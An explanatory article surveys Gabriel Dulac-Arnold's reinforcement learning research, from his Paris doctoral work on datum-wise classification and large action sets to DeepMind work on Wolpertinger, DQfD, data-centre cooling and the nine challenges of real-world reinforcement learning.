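# Gabriel Dulac-Arnold: career and research in reinforcement learning

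## Doctoral work in Paris: classifying with as little information as possible

Gabriel Dulac-Arnold is a researcher in reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning that trains a program to choose actions by rewarding it for their results. He earned his doctorate in Paris at LIP6, the computer science laboratory of the Université Pierre et Marie Curie. He then worked at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, and on the Google Brain team in Paris before moving to Google DeepMind, which Google formed by merging DeepMind and Google Brain in 2023. He is best known for a 2019 paper, written with Daniel Mankowitz and Todd Hester, that lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning in real systems.

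Little biographical information about him is public. His Google Research staff page lists DeepMind before Brain and mentions work on the energy use of data centres, but gives no dates. dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists Paris papers from 2011 to 2014 and his first papers with DeepMind colleagues at the end of 2015, so he probably moved to DeepMind between those dates. LIP6 lists his thesis as "A General Sequential Model for Constrained Classification", supervised by Patrick Gallinari and defended on 7 February 2014. Gallinari and Ludovic Denoyer, both at LIP6, co-wrote all the Paris papers. Philippe Preux, of the University of Lille and the research institute Inria, co-wrote three of them.

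### The basic concepts, in one room

Dulac-Arnold's doctoral work treats classification as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of problems in which each choice affects the next. An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.

A simple example is a heater in one room, with a decision every hour. The states are cold and warm, and the actions are on and off. If the heater is on, the room is warm an hour later; if it is off, the room is cold. The transition probabilities are therefore all one or zero, though a draughty room would have something in between. The reward is −3 for every hour that begins cold and −1 for every hour the heater runs.

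A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. For example, an old thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The return is the total reward over time, and with a discount factor of 0.9, each hour's reward counts nine-tenths as much as the previous hour's. If the room starts cold, the hourly rewards are −4, 0, −4, 0 and so on, and the return is about −21.1.

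The action value, or Q-value, is the return from taking a given action now and following the policy from then on. In a warm room, "off" has an action value of about −18.9 and "on" about −18.1. The thermostat's policy therefore picks the worse action in a warm room. A policy that keeps the heater on there does better, with a return of −13 from a cold start. Policy iteration repeatedly estimates action values and switches to the better action.

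Offline learning is the same task, except that the program has no access to the room and must learn from stored logs of what the thermostat did. The thermostat is then called the behaviour policy. It never ran the heater in a warm room, so the logs contain no example of the one action that would improve on it. This problem arose in Dulac-Arnold's later work at Google but not in his Paris work, because trying out an action on a training example took only computing time.

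### Paying for each feature

A standard classifier takes in the whole input and returns a label. In *Apprentissage séquentiel pour la classification de données complexes*, Denoyer, Dulac and Maes (2014) list the assumptions behind this: the input is known, its structure is known, and it has already been converted into a vector of numbers. Medical diagnosis is a counterexample, because each test costs money and the first result may settle the case or show which test to order next.

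The doctoral papers make the looking part of the classifying. In the fullest version, by Dulac-Arnold, Denoyer and colleagues (2011), in *Datum-Wise Classification*, the classifier starts with no information about an item and acquires its features (the numbers that describe it) one at a time. The quantity to minimise, averaged over the training items, is

classification error + λ × number of features used,

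where λ is the price of one feature. Older methods for using few features choose one subset for the whole dataset. Here the subset can differ from item to item, hence "datum-wise".

In the MDP version of this problem, the state is the item together with a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which features the classifier has acquired so far. An action either acquires one more feature, for a reward of −λ, or gives a label and ends the episode, for a reward of 0 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong. Rewards are not discounted, so their sum over an episode is the loss above with the sign changed, and the policy with the highest return is also the classifier with the lowest loss.

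Suppose each feature carries a penalty of 0.05. If a classifier would be wrong 30% of the time by labelling the item now, the expected return for labelling is −0.30. Acquiring one more feature and then labelling improves the return only if the chance of error falls below 25%. But the action value also includes the effects of later steps. If one feature cuts the error only to 28% and a second cuts it to 12%, acquiring both gives −0.12 − 0.10 = −0.22, so the first is worth acquiring even though it would lower the return on its own. The penalty also limits how many features a policy can usefully acquire. With two equally common classes, a blind guess is wrong half the time, so a policy that acquires more than ten features per item on average does worse than guessing.

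There are too many states to list, so the method estimates action values with a linear model that has a separate set of weights for each action. The model's inputs are the values of the features acquired so far and the mask, which distinguishes a feature whose value is zero from one not yet acquired.

Training is policy iteration with sampled states. The program draws 2,000 states, each a random training item with a random subset of its features revealed. In each state it tries every available action, lets the current policy finish the episode, and records the total reward. These trial runs are called rollouts. A linear regression then learns to predict the total reward from the state and the action, and the new policy takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran ten rounds of this, blending each new policy with the old one to keep training stable.

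With few training examples and many features, such a classifier can overfit by finding a distinctive feature for each item. A second version therefore acquires features in the same learned order for every item and chooses only when to stop.

The experiments used 14 small public datasets, ten with two classes and four with more, with 6 to 60 features each. One baseline was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, with L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and drives many of them to zero. The other was LARS, an algorithm that solves a similar penalised regression for every penalty strength at once. LARS did about as well as the SVM, and the published tables leave it out. The figures below are test accuracies in per cent when the classifiers leave 60% of the features unused, or an average of 60% for the datum-wise classifiers. For these figures,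 the classifiers trained on half the data in the two-class sets and three-quarters in the others.

| Dataset | Classes | Datum-wise, free order | Datum-wise, fixed order | L1-SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splice | 2 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| Liver disorders | 2 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Segment | 7 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 44.8 |
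| Vowel | 11 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 53.7 |
| Wine | 3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 94.0 |

In this setting, the free-order version beats the SVM on seven of the ten two-class sets. Two of those seven margins are under one percentage point, and each figure is an average over only three random splits, so I would not rely on those two.

 

The method's clearest success is on the splice dataset, where it uses fewer than 20% of the features on average but still beats an SVM that uses all of them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to the data falling into separate groups, each with its own informative features.

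On the vehicle dataset, the SVM is more accurate at every training size and sparsity level in the tables. On wine, it leads by up to 16 points when the classifiers can use at least 40% of the features. On breast cancer, it takes the lead when features are scarcest, reaching 90.3% against 82.7% for the free-order version with 80% of features unused. The gains on segment and vowel are also partly due to how features are counted, because the SVM needs a separate model for each class and a feature counts as used if any of those models uses it.

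On the breast cancer data, the classifier mostly labels an item after using either one to three features or all ten. When it mislabels an item, it has almost always used all ten, so it does identify the hard cases, but their features do not contain enough information to label them correctly.

The datum-wise method is slower to train than the baselines, taking from a dozen minutes to an hour compared with a few seconds to a couple of minutes. The computation in each training round grows with the square of the number of features, which rules out problems with thousands of them. Once trained, the method labels a new item about as fast as an ordinary linear classifier. A longer version of the work appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2012.

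### Sentences and image regions

The idea began with *Text Classification* (Dulac-Arnold, Denoyer and Gallinari, 2011), which presents a classifier that goes through a document sentence by sentence. Its actions are to read the next sentence, assign a category, or stop. In the paper's example, it reads two sentences, assigns the category "cocoa", reads a third and stops. The state combines the average word statistics of the sentences read so far, those of the latest sentence, and any categories already assigned.

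When each document has a single category, the reward is 1 for the right one and 0 otherwise. There is no penalty for reading, so it is a little surprising that the classifier learns to stop early. This is probably because training treats every action that leads to the best final result as a good one. If the first sentence is enough to identify the category, labelling at once and reading on both count as good actions. The datum-wise loss, published a few months later, explicitly penalised the use of information, so stopping early no longer depended on this side effect of training.

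On three single-category collections, the classifier did about as well as an SVM when there were plenty of training documents and better when there were few. With 1% of the documents for training, it was ahead by about 5 points on a set of Reuters news stories and 10 points on newsgroup posts. Both methods' figures are the best over several hand-tuned settings, so both are probably too high. With 30% of the Reuters documents for training, it read 41% of a document on average, reading very little of most documents and all of a few. On a fourth collection, where a document can have several categories and another can always turn up in the last sentence, it read everything and did worse than the SVM on large training sets.

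For images, Dulac-Arnold, Denoyer and colleagues (2013), in *Sequentially Generated Instance-Dependent Image Representations for Classification*, replaced the penalty for using information with a fixed limit on the number of regions the program could look at. Nicolas Thome and Matthieu Cord, computer vision researchers at LIP6, joined as co-authors. The program divides an image into 16 regions and looks at a central one first. It then picks more regions one at a time until it reaches the limit, choosing each based on what the earlier ones contained.

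The program trains in reverse order, starting with the classifier, which it trains on random sets of regions so that it can handle any selection. It then trains the rule for choosing the last region. Starting from a random partial selection, it tries every remaining region and keeps those that lead the classifier to the right label as examples to imitate. Next it trains the rule for the second-to-last region, using the rule it has already learned to choose the last one, and continues back to the first choice.

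On photographs of people with musical instruments, where the task is to tell playing from holding, the classifier needed only eight of the 16 regions to do as well as with the full image. On a set of 15 kinds of scene, it needed ten. With 8 to 12 regions, the instrument classifier did better than with all 16, presumably because it skipped misleading background. But much of this performance comes from the classifier rather than from the choice of regions. Compared with picking eight regions at random, the learned choice added about 4 points on the instruments. It added less on the scenes, where almost any region gives a clue. It also helps little when the classifier uses very few or very many regions.

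Later researchers used neural networks to implement the reading idea. In *JUMPER*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2018) trained a network to label a text as soon as it has enough evidence. This cut the amount of reading by 30–40%, with accuracy comparable to or better than that of the leading models of the time. Denoyer continued in a similar direction in Paris. EDITE de Paris' *Machine learning for sequential interactive models* describes a doctoral project under his supervision on classifiers that choose where to look and can also ask a person questions.

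### Codes for large action sets

In the datum-wise method, every feature is an action, and training has to try them all in every sampled state. This causes the method's quadratic complexity, and the same difficulty arises in any reinforcement learning problem with hundreds of separate actions. *Fast Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Sets using Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dulac-Arnold, Denoyer and colleagues, 2012) addresses the general problem.

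They started from an existing method, rollout classification policy iteration (RCPI). It tries every action with rollouts in each sampled state, then trains a classifier to predict the best action from the state. The usual classifier has one yes-or-no component per action. With A actions, RCPI has to try A actions in each state, and every step of every rollout evaluates all A components, so the computation grows as A².

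Each action can be given a binary code, which takes eight bits for 256 actions (action 5 is 00000101). The first of the two new methods, ERCPI, still tries all 256 actions, but it trains only eight classifiers, one per bit, whose combined outputs identify the chosen action. This reduces the amount of computation to the order of A log A, where A is the number of actions.

The second method, BRCPI, also avoids trying all 256 actions one by one. For each bit, it sets up a separate MDP with the original states and just two actions, 0 and 1. Choosing 1 means drawing at random one of the 128 original actions that have a 1 in that position. The program solves the eight problems independently, in parallel if enough machines are available, then combines the answers. It has only 16 options to try per state, and the computation grows only as log A.

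Eight-bit codes use up every possible pattern, so a single wrong bit turns action 5 into another valid action, such as 133. Error-correcting codes guard against this by using more bits than are needed to tell the actions apart. If any two codes differ in at least seven places, the program can get three bits wrong and still find the right action by choosing the one with the nearest code. In the experiments, 100 actions had 46-bit codes, though seven bits would have been enough to distinguish them. The extra bits also help when some bits group the actions in ways unrelated to the task. The predictions for those bits are noise, which the more useful bits can outweigh.

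Two weaknesses remain even with longer codes. BRCPI scores each half of the actions by their average, so a half with one excellent action and 127 poor ones can look bad. Each small policy also learns independently of the others. In the tests, BRCPI earned lower rewards than the other two methods but was much faster. On Mountain Car, a standard problem about driving a car up a hill, one round of training with 100 actions took 4,698 seconds with RCPI, 3,378 with ERCPI and 374 with BRCPI, about 12.5 times faster than RCPI.

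The other test was a maze in which each action is a sequence of moves, so similar-looking actions can have very different results. With 719 actions, a round of RCPI or ERCPI would have taken days. BRCPI needed a few hours and found a policy clearly better than random moves, though random moves are a weak baseline. All three methods assume that the learner can start from any state and run as many simulations as it needs, which is possible in a maze but rarely with physical equipment.

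Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggested using BRCPI to find a decent policy quickly and ERCPI to refine it, but did not test the combination. They also expected codes fitted to the problem to work better than random ones, particularly when the similarity between actions can be measured. Dulac-Arnold returned to large action sets at DeepMind in 2015, with a different method.

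## Research at DeepMind: large action sets, human demonstrations and data-centre cooling

Dulac-Arnold had joined DeepMind by December 2015, when his first papers listing that affiliation came out. It is unclear when he left. A DeepMind patent application from January 2017 gives his location as London. A paper from November 2017 still lists him under Google DeepMind, but it gives a personal e-mail address for him and Google addresses for nearly all his co-authors, so he may already have left. After that paper, dblp lists nothing new by him until 2019.

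His Google Research page describes his DeepMind job as bringing reinforcement learning to real-world problems, many of them Google's own, such as data-centre energy use. A cooling plant has an enormous number of possible settings, and there is plenty of data on how its previous controllers ran it, but usually no accurate simulator to train on. Most of his DeepMind papers deal with one of these features. One exception, *The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016), which he co-authored, introduced a neural network that learns an abstract model of its environment and runs it forward several steps to predict future reward. The network predicted more accurately than standard deep networks on random mazes and simulated pool.

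### Choosing among a million actions

A program that always takes the action with the highest Q-value has to estimate the value of every action before each move. In Paris, Dulac-Arnold had reduced this work by giving actions binary codes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015) instead describes each action by a vector of meaningful numbers, so that similar actions lie close together. For a motor, the vector can be a single number, the force.

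Their method, Wolpertinger, chooses an action in three steps. A neural network called the actor takes the state and outputs a point in the space of action vectors. This point rarely matches a real action, so a nearest-neighbour search finds the k real actions closest to it. A second network, the critic, estimates the Q-value of each, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate.

With a million actions and k = 100, the program runs the actor once and the critic 100 times, instead of running the critic a million times. It also has to search for the nearest actions. An exact search measures the distance to all million actions, although each measurement takes much less computation than running a network. An approximate search arranges the actions in a tree beforehand and follows the branches towards the point, but sometimes misses a close neighbour. If each branching halves the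 remaining actions, this search takes about 20 steps for a million actions and 21 for two million.

For training, they used deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm that their co-authors Timothy Lillicrap and Jonathan Hunt had helped develop earlier in 2015. The critic learns from the actions the program took and the rewards that followed. The actor learns from the critic, as training shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest. The critic therefore has to give sensible values at points that don't correspond to any real action, which is only realistic if similar actions have similar values.

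Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also calculated how much a larger k helps in a simplified case. Suppose the critic's value at the actor's point is Q. Each nearby action has a probability p of being a bad one, worth Q − c. Otherwise its value is random, spread evenly between Q − b and Q + b. The best of k such actions is then worth, on average,

Q + b − pᵏ(c − b) − [2b / (k + 1)] × [(1 − pᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − p)].

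If p = 0.3, b = 1 and c = 5, a single neighbour is worth Q − 1.5 on average. The best of ten is worth Q + 0.74, the best of 100 is worth Q + 0.97, and the best of 1,000 is worth Q + 0.997. No action can be worth more than Q + 1, so going from 100 to 1,000 neighbours gains almost nothing and takes ten times as many runs of the critic.

The experiments covered three kinds of task. The speeds below are for exact search.

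| Task | Actions | k | Training steps per second | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 1,000,000 | 1 | 18 | Good policy |
| Cart-pole | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.6 | Did not converge in the same time |
| Puddle world | 1,048,576 | 1 | 4.8 | Near-optimal policy |
| Puddle world | 1,048,576 | All | 0.1 | Never reached its first evaluation |
| Recommendations | 13,138 | 1 | 31 | Failed to learn |
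| Recommendations | 13,138 | 656 | 10 | Similar to scoring every item |
| Recommendations | 13,138 | All | 1.5 | Good, but slow to train |

In cart-pole, the program pushes a cart back and forth to swing up a pole and balance it. The force is divided into a million levels. Neighbouring levels give practically the same push, so one neighbour is enough.

In puddle world, the program crosses a 50-by-50 grid, and each action is a plan of 20 moves, each either right or down. With approximate search and k = 1, it trained at 125 steps per second, 1,250 times as fast as when it scored every plan. The paper presents this as a speed-up for equivalent performance, but the version that scored every plan was too slow to evaluate. Mistakes also matter little in this task, because many plans are equally good and even random moves eventually reach the goal.

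The recommendation task is harder. It simulates users with data from a live recommendation engine, and the action is the next item to suggest. Some situations call for an item that is rarely useful elsewhere and whose neighbours are poor substitutes, so k = 1 failed, but scoring 5% of the items was enough. Approximate searches that found only 70% or 90% of the true neighbours clearly reduced performance, although even the crudest search did no harm in puddle world.

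The method fails if nearby actions have unrelated effects. The direction in which the critic's estimate rises is then a poor guide to the good actions, and the k neighbours are no better than a random sample. With a million actions and k = 100, such a sample has a one in 10,000 chance of containing the best action. A larger k improves the odds but reduces the time saved. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggested learning the action vectors during training, so that badly placed actions could move.

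Another limit is that the search needs a list of all the actions. *Dynamic Neighborhood Construction for Structured Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2023) avoids this by making small changes to the proposed action to generate its neighbours. This method works for structured sets of up to 10⁷³ actions. Researchers still use Wolpertinger as a baseline, for example in *Breaking the Grid* (2026).

In a companion paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes*, Sunehag, Evans and colleagues (2015) extended the approach to choosing whole lists of recommendations. They found that valuing the list as a whole worked much better than listing the items with the highest individual values.

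In the main paper's recommendation experiments, the program explored by picking from a set of promising items supplied by the simulator. With purely random exploration, it typically did half as well on the larger tasks. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argued that this reliance matters less in practice, because a real system usually has an existing controller that can provide a reasonable starting point.

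### Starting from human demonstrations

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) describes DQfD, a method that starts a program's training with demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person or controller doing the task. Todd Hester led the work, and Dulac-Arnold was one of 14 authors. DQfD builds on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-value of each action. The network trains on the demonstrations for 750,000 updates before the program starts to act for itself.

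Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This can fail badly when the only data are demonstrations, as the one-room heater from the previous section shows. The thermostat's logs contain only "on" in a cold room and "off" in a warm one. Suppose all values start at zero. The logs never show "off" in a cold room, so its value stays at zero. "On" in a cold room has a reward of −4 and leads to a warm room, where the best value is still zero, so its value settles at −4. The program therefore leaves the heater off in the cold, because the action missing from the logs has the higher estimated value.

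DQfD prevents this with a margin term, which it adds to the training loss for each demonstrated state:

maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for all others. The term is zero when the value of the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action. In the heater example, it pushes the value of "off" below that of "on" in a cold room, and the value of "on" below that of "off" in a warm one. The values of the logged actions can then settle at the correct −21.1 and −18.9, and the program starts by copying the thermostat.

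The full loss adds three other terms to the margin term:

- **One-step error:** the squared difference between the estimated Q-value and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The current network picks that next action and an older copy of the network values it, which reduces overestimation.
- **Ten-step error:** the same comparison, but with ten steps of actual rewards before the estimate. This carries the value of a good outcome back to earlier moves more quickly.
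- **Weight penalty:** a small penalty on large network weights, to limit overfitting to the demonstrations.

With the margin term alone, the program would learn to imitate the demonstrator, but its Q-values would not be consistent predictions of return, so they would be a poor starting point for later Q-learning.

Once the program starts acting, it trains on a mixture of demonstrations and its own experience. When the memory is full, it overwrites its oldest experience but never the demonstrations. It samples records with larger prediction errors more often and gives demonstrations a bonus. With the published settings, a demonstration with no prediction error is about 16 times as likely to be sampled as one of the program's own records with no error, but only about 1.3 times as likely if both have an error of 1. The mixture therefore changes during training, and in the hardest games the share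 of demonstrations grew as the program reached new screens.

The margin term applies to the demonstrations throughout training, so in a warm room the thermostat's logs keep pushing the value of "on" below that of "off", even though "on" is the better action. The program's own experience has to outweigh the logs.

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. A human played each game three to 12 times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. The main baseline was a strong version of deep Q-learning that used no demonstrations.

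- DQfD scored higher than the baseline over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games. On average, the baseline needed 83 million steps to catch up.
- It had a higher mean score than pure imitation in 39 games.
- It beat the best human demonstration in 14 games.
- It beat the best previously published results in 11 games. In Hero, for example, it scored 105,929, compared with 23,038.

The early lead is the most convincing result, because the baseline used the same rewards and much of the same training method. The 11 records are harder to interpret because many earlier programs treated every reward above 1 as 1, so a reward of 25,000 points in the game Private Eye counted the same as a reward of 10. DQfD used a logarithmic scale that preserved the difference, which probably accounts for some of its advantage over them.

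Further tests on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert supported the design of the loss. Without the margin term, the program scored much lower at the start and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step error hurt its initial performance nearly as much. Simply filling the memory with demonstrations at the start did not work well either.

Atari games are still very different from an industrial plant, where a controller that acts every five minutes would take nine and a half years to complete a million steps.

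*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later used DQfD as its training algorithm. Demonstrations now guide the reinforcement learning of large language models too. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that mix expert solutions with the model's own attempts, or give the model the start of a solution to complete. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports better results from training on demonstrations first and using reinforcement learning afterwards than from mixing the two.

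### Cooling Google's data centres

Dulac-Arnold's contribution to the data-centre work is unclear. A patent by Evans, Gao and colleagues (2020), *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks*, filed in January 2017, lists him and Hester among its six inventors. Neither the patent nor his Google page describes who did what, and he did not sign either of DeepMind's two public posts about the results.

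The first post, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), describes a system that recommended settings to human operators. Its neural networks learned from past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, power use and pump speeds. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would keep the data centre within operating limits.

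The system described in the patent can choose its settings by dividing each one into discrete levels, such as 21 positions for a valve, and listing every combination. Five settings with 21 levels each give about 4.1 million combinations. The system discards any combination predicted to break an operating limit, then scores the rest. This is model-based planning, which means choosing actions by predicting their results with a learned model. The system does not use the nearest-neighbour shortcut from the 2015 paper, presumably because hourly recommendations leave time for a full search.

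The predictions are least reliable for combinations that operators have rarely tried. To address this, the patent proposes training several networks, for example ten, on different samples of the data and measuring how much their predictions differ. Suppose setting A has an average predicted PUE of 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and setting B has an average of 1.11 with a standard deviation of 0.005. A system designed to be cautious adds the standard deviation to the average, getting 1.13 for A and 1.115 for B, and chooses B because a lower PUE is better. A system designed to explore subtracts the standard deviation instead and chooses A.

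Evans and Gao reported a 40% reduction in cooling energy at a live data centre, equivalent to a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. The percentage saving for the whole building is much smaller. At an initial PUE of 1.20, for example, a 15% cut in overhead would lower PUE to 1.17 and save 2.5% of total energy. The post's graph covers a typical day of testing, when PUE fell sharply with the system on and rose again with it off. This is good evidence that the recommendations worked, but it does not show how much they would save over a year or at other sites.

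Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. By 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, it read the sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the selected action to the site.

The post lists eight safety mechanisms. The system rejects actions when its predictions have low confidence. It checks its chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks it again against its own. While running, the system monitors itself for violations and stays in constant communication with the plant. If it breaks a limit, it automatically switches to a neutral state, with a smooth handover to avoid sudden changes. Conventional control rules are available as a backup,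 and operators can take over at any time.

Gamble and Gao reported that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% lower than in the past when the system launched, and about 30% lower after nine months. They attributed the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples. Savings and data did rise together, but nine months is too short to rule out other causes, such as the seasons. The 30% is not directly comparable with the 40% from 2016, because the measures differ and the operators had restricted the newer system to a narrower range of settings for safety.

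Savings were smaller when DeepMind and Google tried reinforcement learning outside Google's own buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live experiments with the building-management company Trane Technologies, where savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The main difficulties included evaluating a policy, learning from existing logs and staying within operating limits.

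## Preparing reinforcement learning for real systems: the nine challenges

By 2019, Dulac-Arnold was working on the Google Brain team in Paris. Reinforcement learning had already produced programs that beat people at Go and many Atari games, but it was spreading much more slowly in real systems. He and two DeepMind researchers, Daniel Mankowitz in London and Todd Hester in Seattle, set out the reasons in a workshop paper. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that most research relies on things a simulator provides but a real system doesn't, such as endless data and mistakes that do no harm. It lists nine obstacles and suggests how to measure progress on most of them.

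Hester came from robotics and had led DeepMind's work on learning from demonstrations. In *Research Interests*, he describes a doctoral thesis on TEXPLORE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that he tested on two robot platforms, and a win at the 2012 RoboCup robot football competition. He had left DeepMind by the time a follow-up to the 2019 paper appeared in 2020. Mankowitz had worked on policies that still function when a system differs from the model used in training. His later papers, listed on csauthors.net, include a 2023 *Nature* article on using reinforcement learning to discover faster sorting algorithms. It is unclear where either works now.

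### Nine checks before deployment

The paper presents the challenges as research problems, but they also work as a checklist for anyone about to deploy a learned controller on a real system.

1. Can the program learn a usable policy from the existing controller's logs? Owners usually require a minimum level of performance before they give a new controller access. The proposed measure is the return of the first policy, which the program learns from those logs alone.
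2. Can it learn from little data? There is often only one plant, so exploratory actions have real costs, and a single time step can last anywhere from an hour to several months on slow systems. The measure is the smallest amount of data that gets the program to a required return.
3. Can it handle the number of sensors and possible actions? The paper suggests looking at how closely the actions are related as well as how many there are, because millions of related actions are much easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones.
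4. Does it stay within its safety limits, during training as well as afterwards? The measure is the number of violations of each limit.
5. Does it still work when conditions are hidden or changing? Sensors rarely show the wear in a motor or the dirt in a pipe, so the same action can slowly start to have a different effect. The measure is the average return over several altered versions of the system, alongside the worst result.
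6. Do the owners know what they want? The measure is a separate total for each goal, with extra attention to the worst cases.
7. Can the people who run the system understand the policy? The paper suggests user studies.
8. Does the program respond in time? A recommendation system has milliseconds and a building controller has minutes. The paper has no score for this, but it requires tests to run at the system's real speed.
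9. Can it cope with delays? The response to a recommendation may take weeks to arrive. The measure is how far the return falls as testers add artificial delays.

The first check is hard because engineers want to know how good the new policy is before they run it. One technique, importance sampling, reweights the old results. If the old controller chose a high fan speed 10% of the time and the new policy would choose it 50% of the time, each logged result at high speed counts five times. Over ten such decisions in a row, the weights multiply to nearly ten million, so a few lucky or unlucky logs can determine the whole estimate. If the old controller never chose high speed, like the thermostat that never ran the heater in a warm room, there are no high-speed results to reweight.

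### Safety limits

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues express safety as a constrained MDP, an MDP in which the program maximises its return while keeping specified costs below set limits:

maximise R(π) subject to Cᵏ(π) ≤ Vₖ, for k = 1, …, K.

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its return, and K is the number of constraints. Cᵏ(π) is the policy's cost under constraint k, and Vₖ is the maximum cost allowed. The cost can be a total, a discounted total or an average. If the cost is 1 at each step with a violation and 0 at every other step, the total is the number of violations.

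The paper recommends keeping a separate count for each constraint. Suppose that in one month, controller A lets a plant's water get too warm 3 times and restarts a pump too soon 40 times. Controller B's counts are reversed, so each controller has 43 violations in total. If the owner can accept 5 warm-water violations and 50 early restarts, controller A is within both limits, while controller B has eight times the permitted number of warm-water violations. Separate counts still don't measure the size of each violation, so an excess of a tenth of a degree counts the same as an excess of ten degrees.

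Many plants have a fallback controller that takes over when the learned one breaks a limit. The paper advises against relying on it, and the 2020 follow-up explains that a learner that does so can settle on a poor policy that leaves the hard part to the fallback. For example, if the fallback always takes over just before the water gets too warm, the learner is never penalized for overheating and has no reason to stay away from the limit.

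The logs are little help here, because a well-run plant rarely breaks its limits. Operators also take many constraints for granted and never write them down. When a limit is flexible, the program can learn policies for different values of Vₖ, so the owner can see how much extra return each relaxation would bring.

"Safety" in these papers therefore means keeping a controller within specified limits, some of which protect people while others protect equipment or save money. His two papers on the challenges and his Google Research page contain no statements on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation.

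### Unclear and competing goals

A constrained MDP still needs a reward to maximise, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that system owners often have no clear idea of what they want to optimise. An owner may ask for lower energy use, get it, and only then discover that the new policy has worsened something else they cared about. Much of the work of deploying reinforcement learning is agreeing on the reward with the system's owners.

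The usual solution is a weighted sum of several rewards, such as one for speed and one for saving energy. The paper recommends reporting each reward separately, because two policies with the same sum can balance them very differently.

Averages over users or machines hide similar differences. Suppose a policy scores 100 on nine factory robots and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 85 on all ten. The first has the higher average, 90 against 85, but a factory that needs every robot to work should choose the second. Conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst results, shows the difference. For the worst tenth, it is 0 for the first policy and 85 for the second.

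### Measuring the difficulties in simulation

The 2019 paper proposed tests but reported no results. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues ran experiments on all nine challenges except explainability. The journal *Machine Learning* published the study in 2021 under a different title.

Dulac-Arnold and his colleagues used two of the strongest algorithms of the time. D4PG extends the actor-critic method behind Wolpertinger, and its critic predicts the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. DMPO samples several actions in each state, gives more weight to those with higher estimated values and trains the policy to favour them. They trained each algorithm for 30,000 episodes on each of four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged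 robot and a humanoid walk.

| Difficulty | How the study introduced it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delays | A buffer held back actions, observations or rewards | Late actions and observations quickly hurt performance; late rewards did little harm below about 100 steps, except on the humanoid |
| Faulty sensors | Readings froze or dropped out at random | Significant losses; mild freezing did less harm than mild dropouts |
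| Changing conditions | The pole, limbs or joints changed between episodes | Slower learning, especially with large changes |
| Many inputs | Up to 100 meaningless variables joined the real ones | Little effect on final performance |
| Slow computation | The program repeated each action for up to 20 steps | Losses grew with repetition; the four-legged robot, the most stable, coped best |

For safety, the study set limits on quantities such as joint speed and foot force. In the first test the learner ignored them, so the counts show only how often a program breaks limits that play no part in its reward. Violations also clustered at certain moments, such as while the cart was swinging back and forth. A second test mixed the two aims:

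(1 − α) × task reward + α × number of constraints satisfied.

Raising α soon reduced violations, but raising it too far ruined performance on the task.

Learning from logs was difficult even without the other problems. The logs came from policies at about 75% of full performance. D4PG failed on every task. Critic regularised regression, an algorithm that copies the logged actions it estimates to be better than average, did reasonably well on the walker and four-legged robot tasks but failed on the other two.

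The study shows most of these losses only in graphs, but it includes a table of exact scores for several difficulties combined. The scores below are for D4PG, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Task | No difficulties | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

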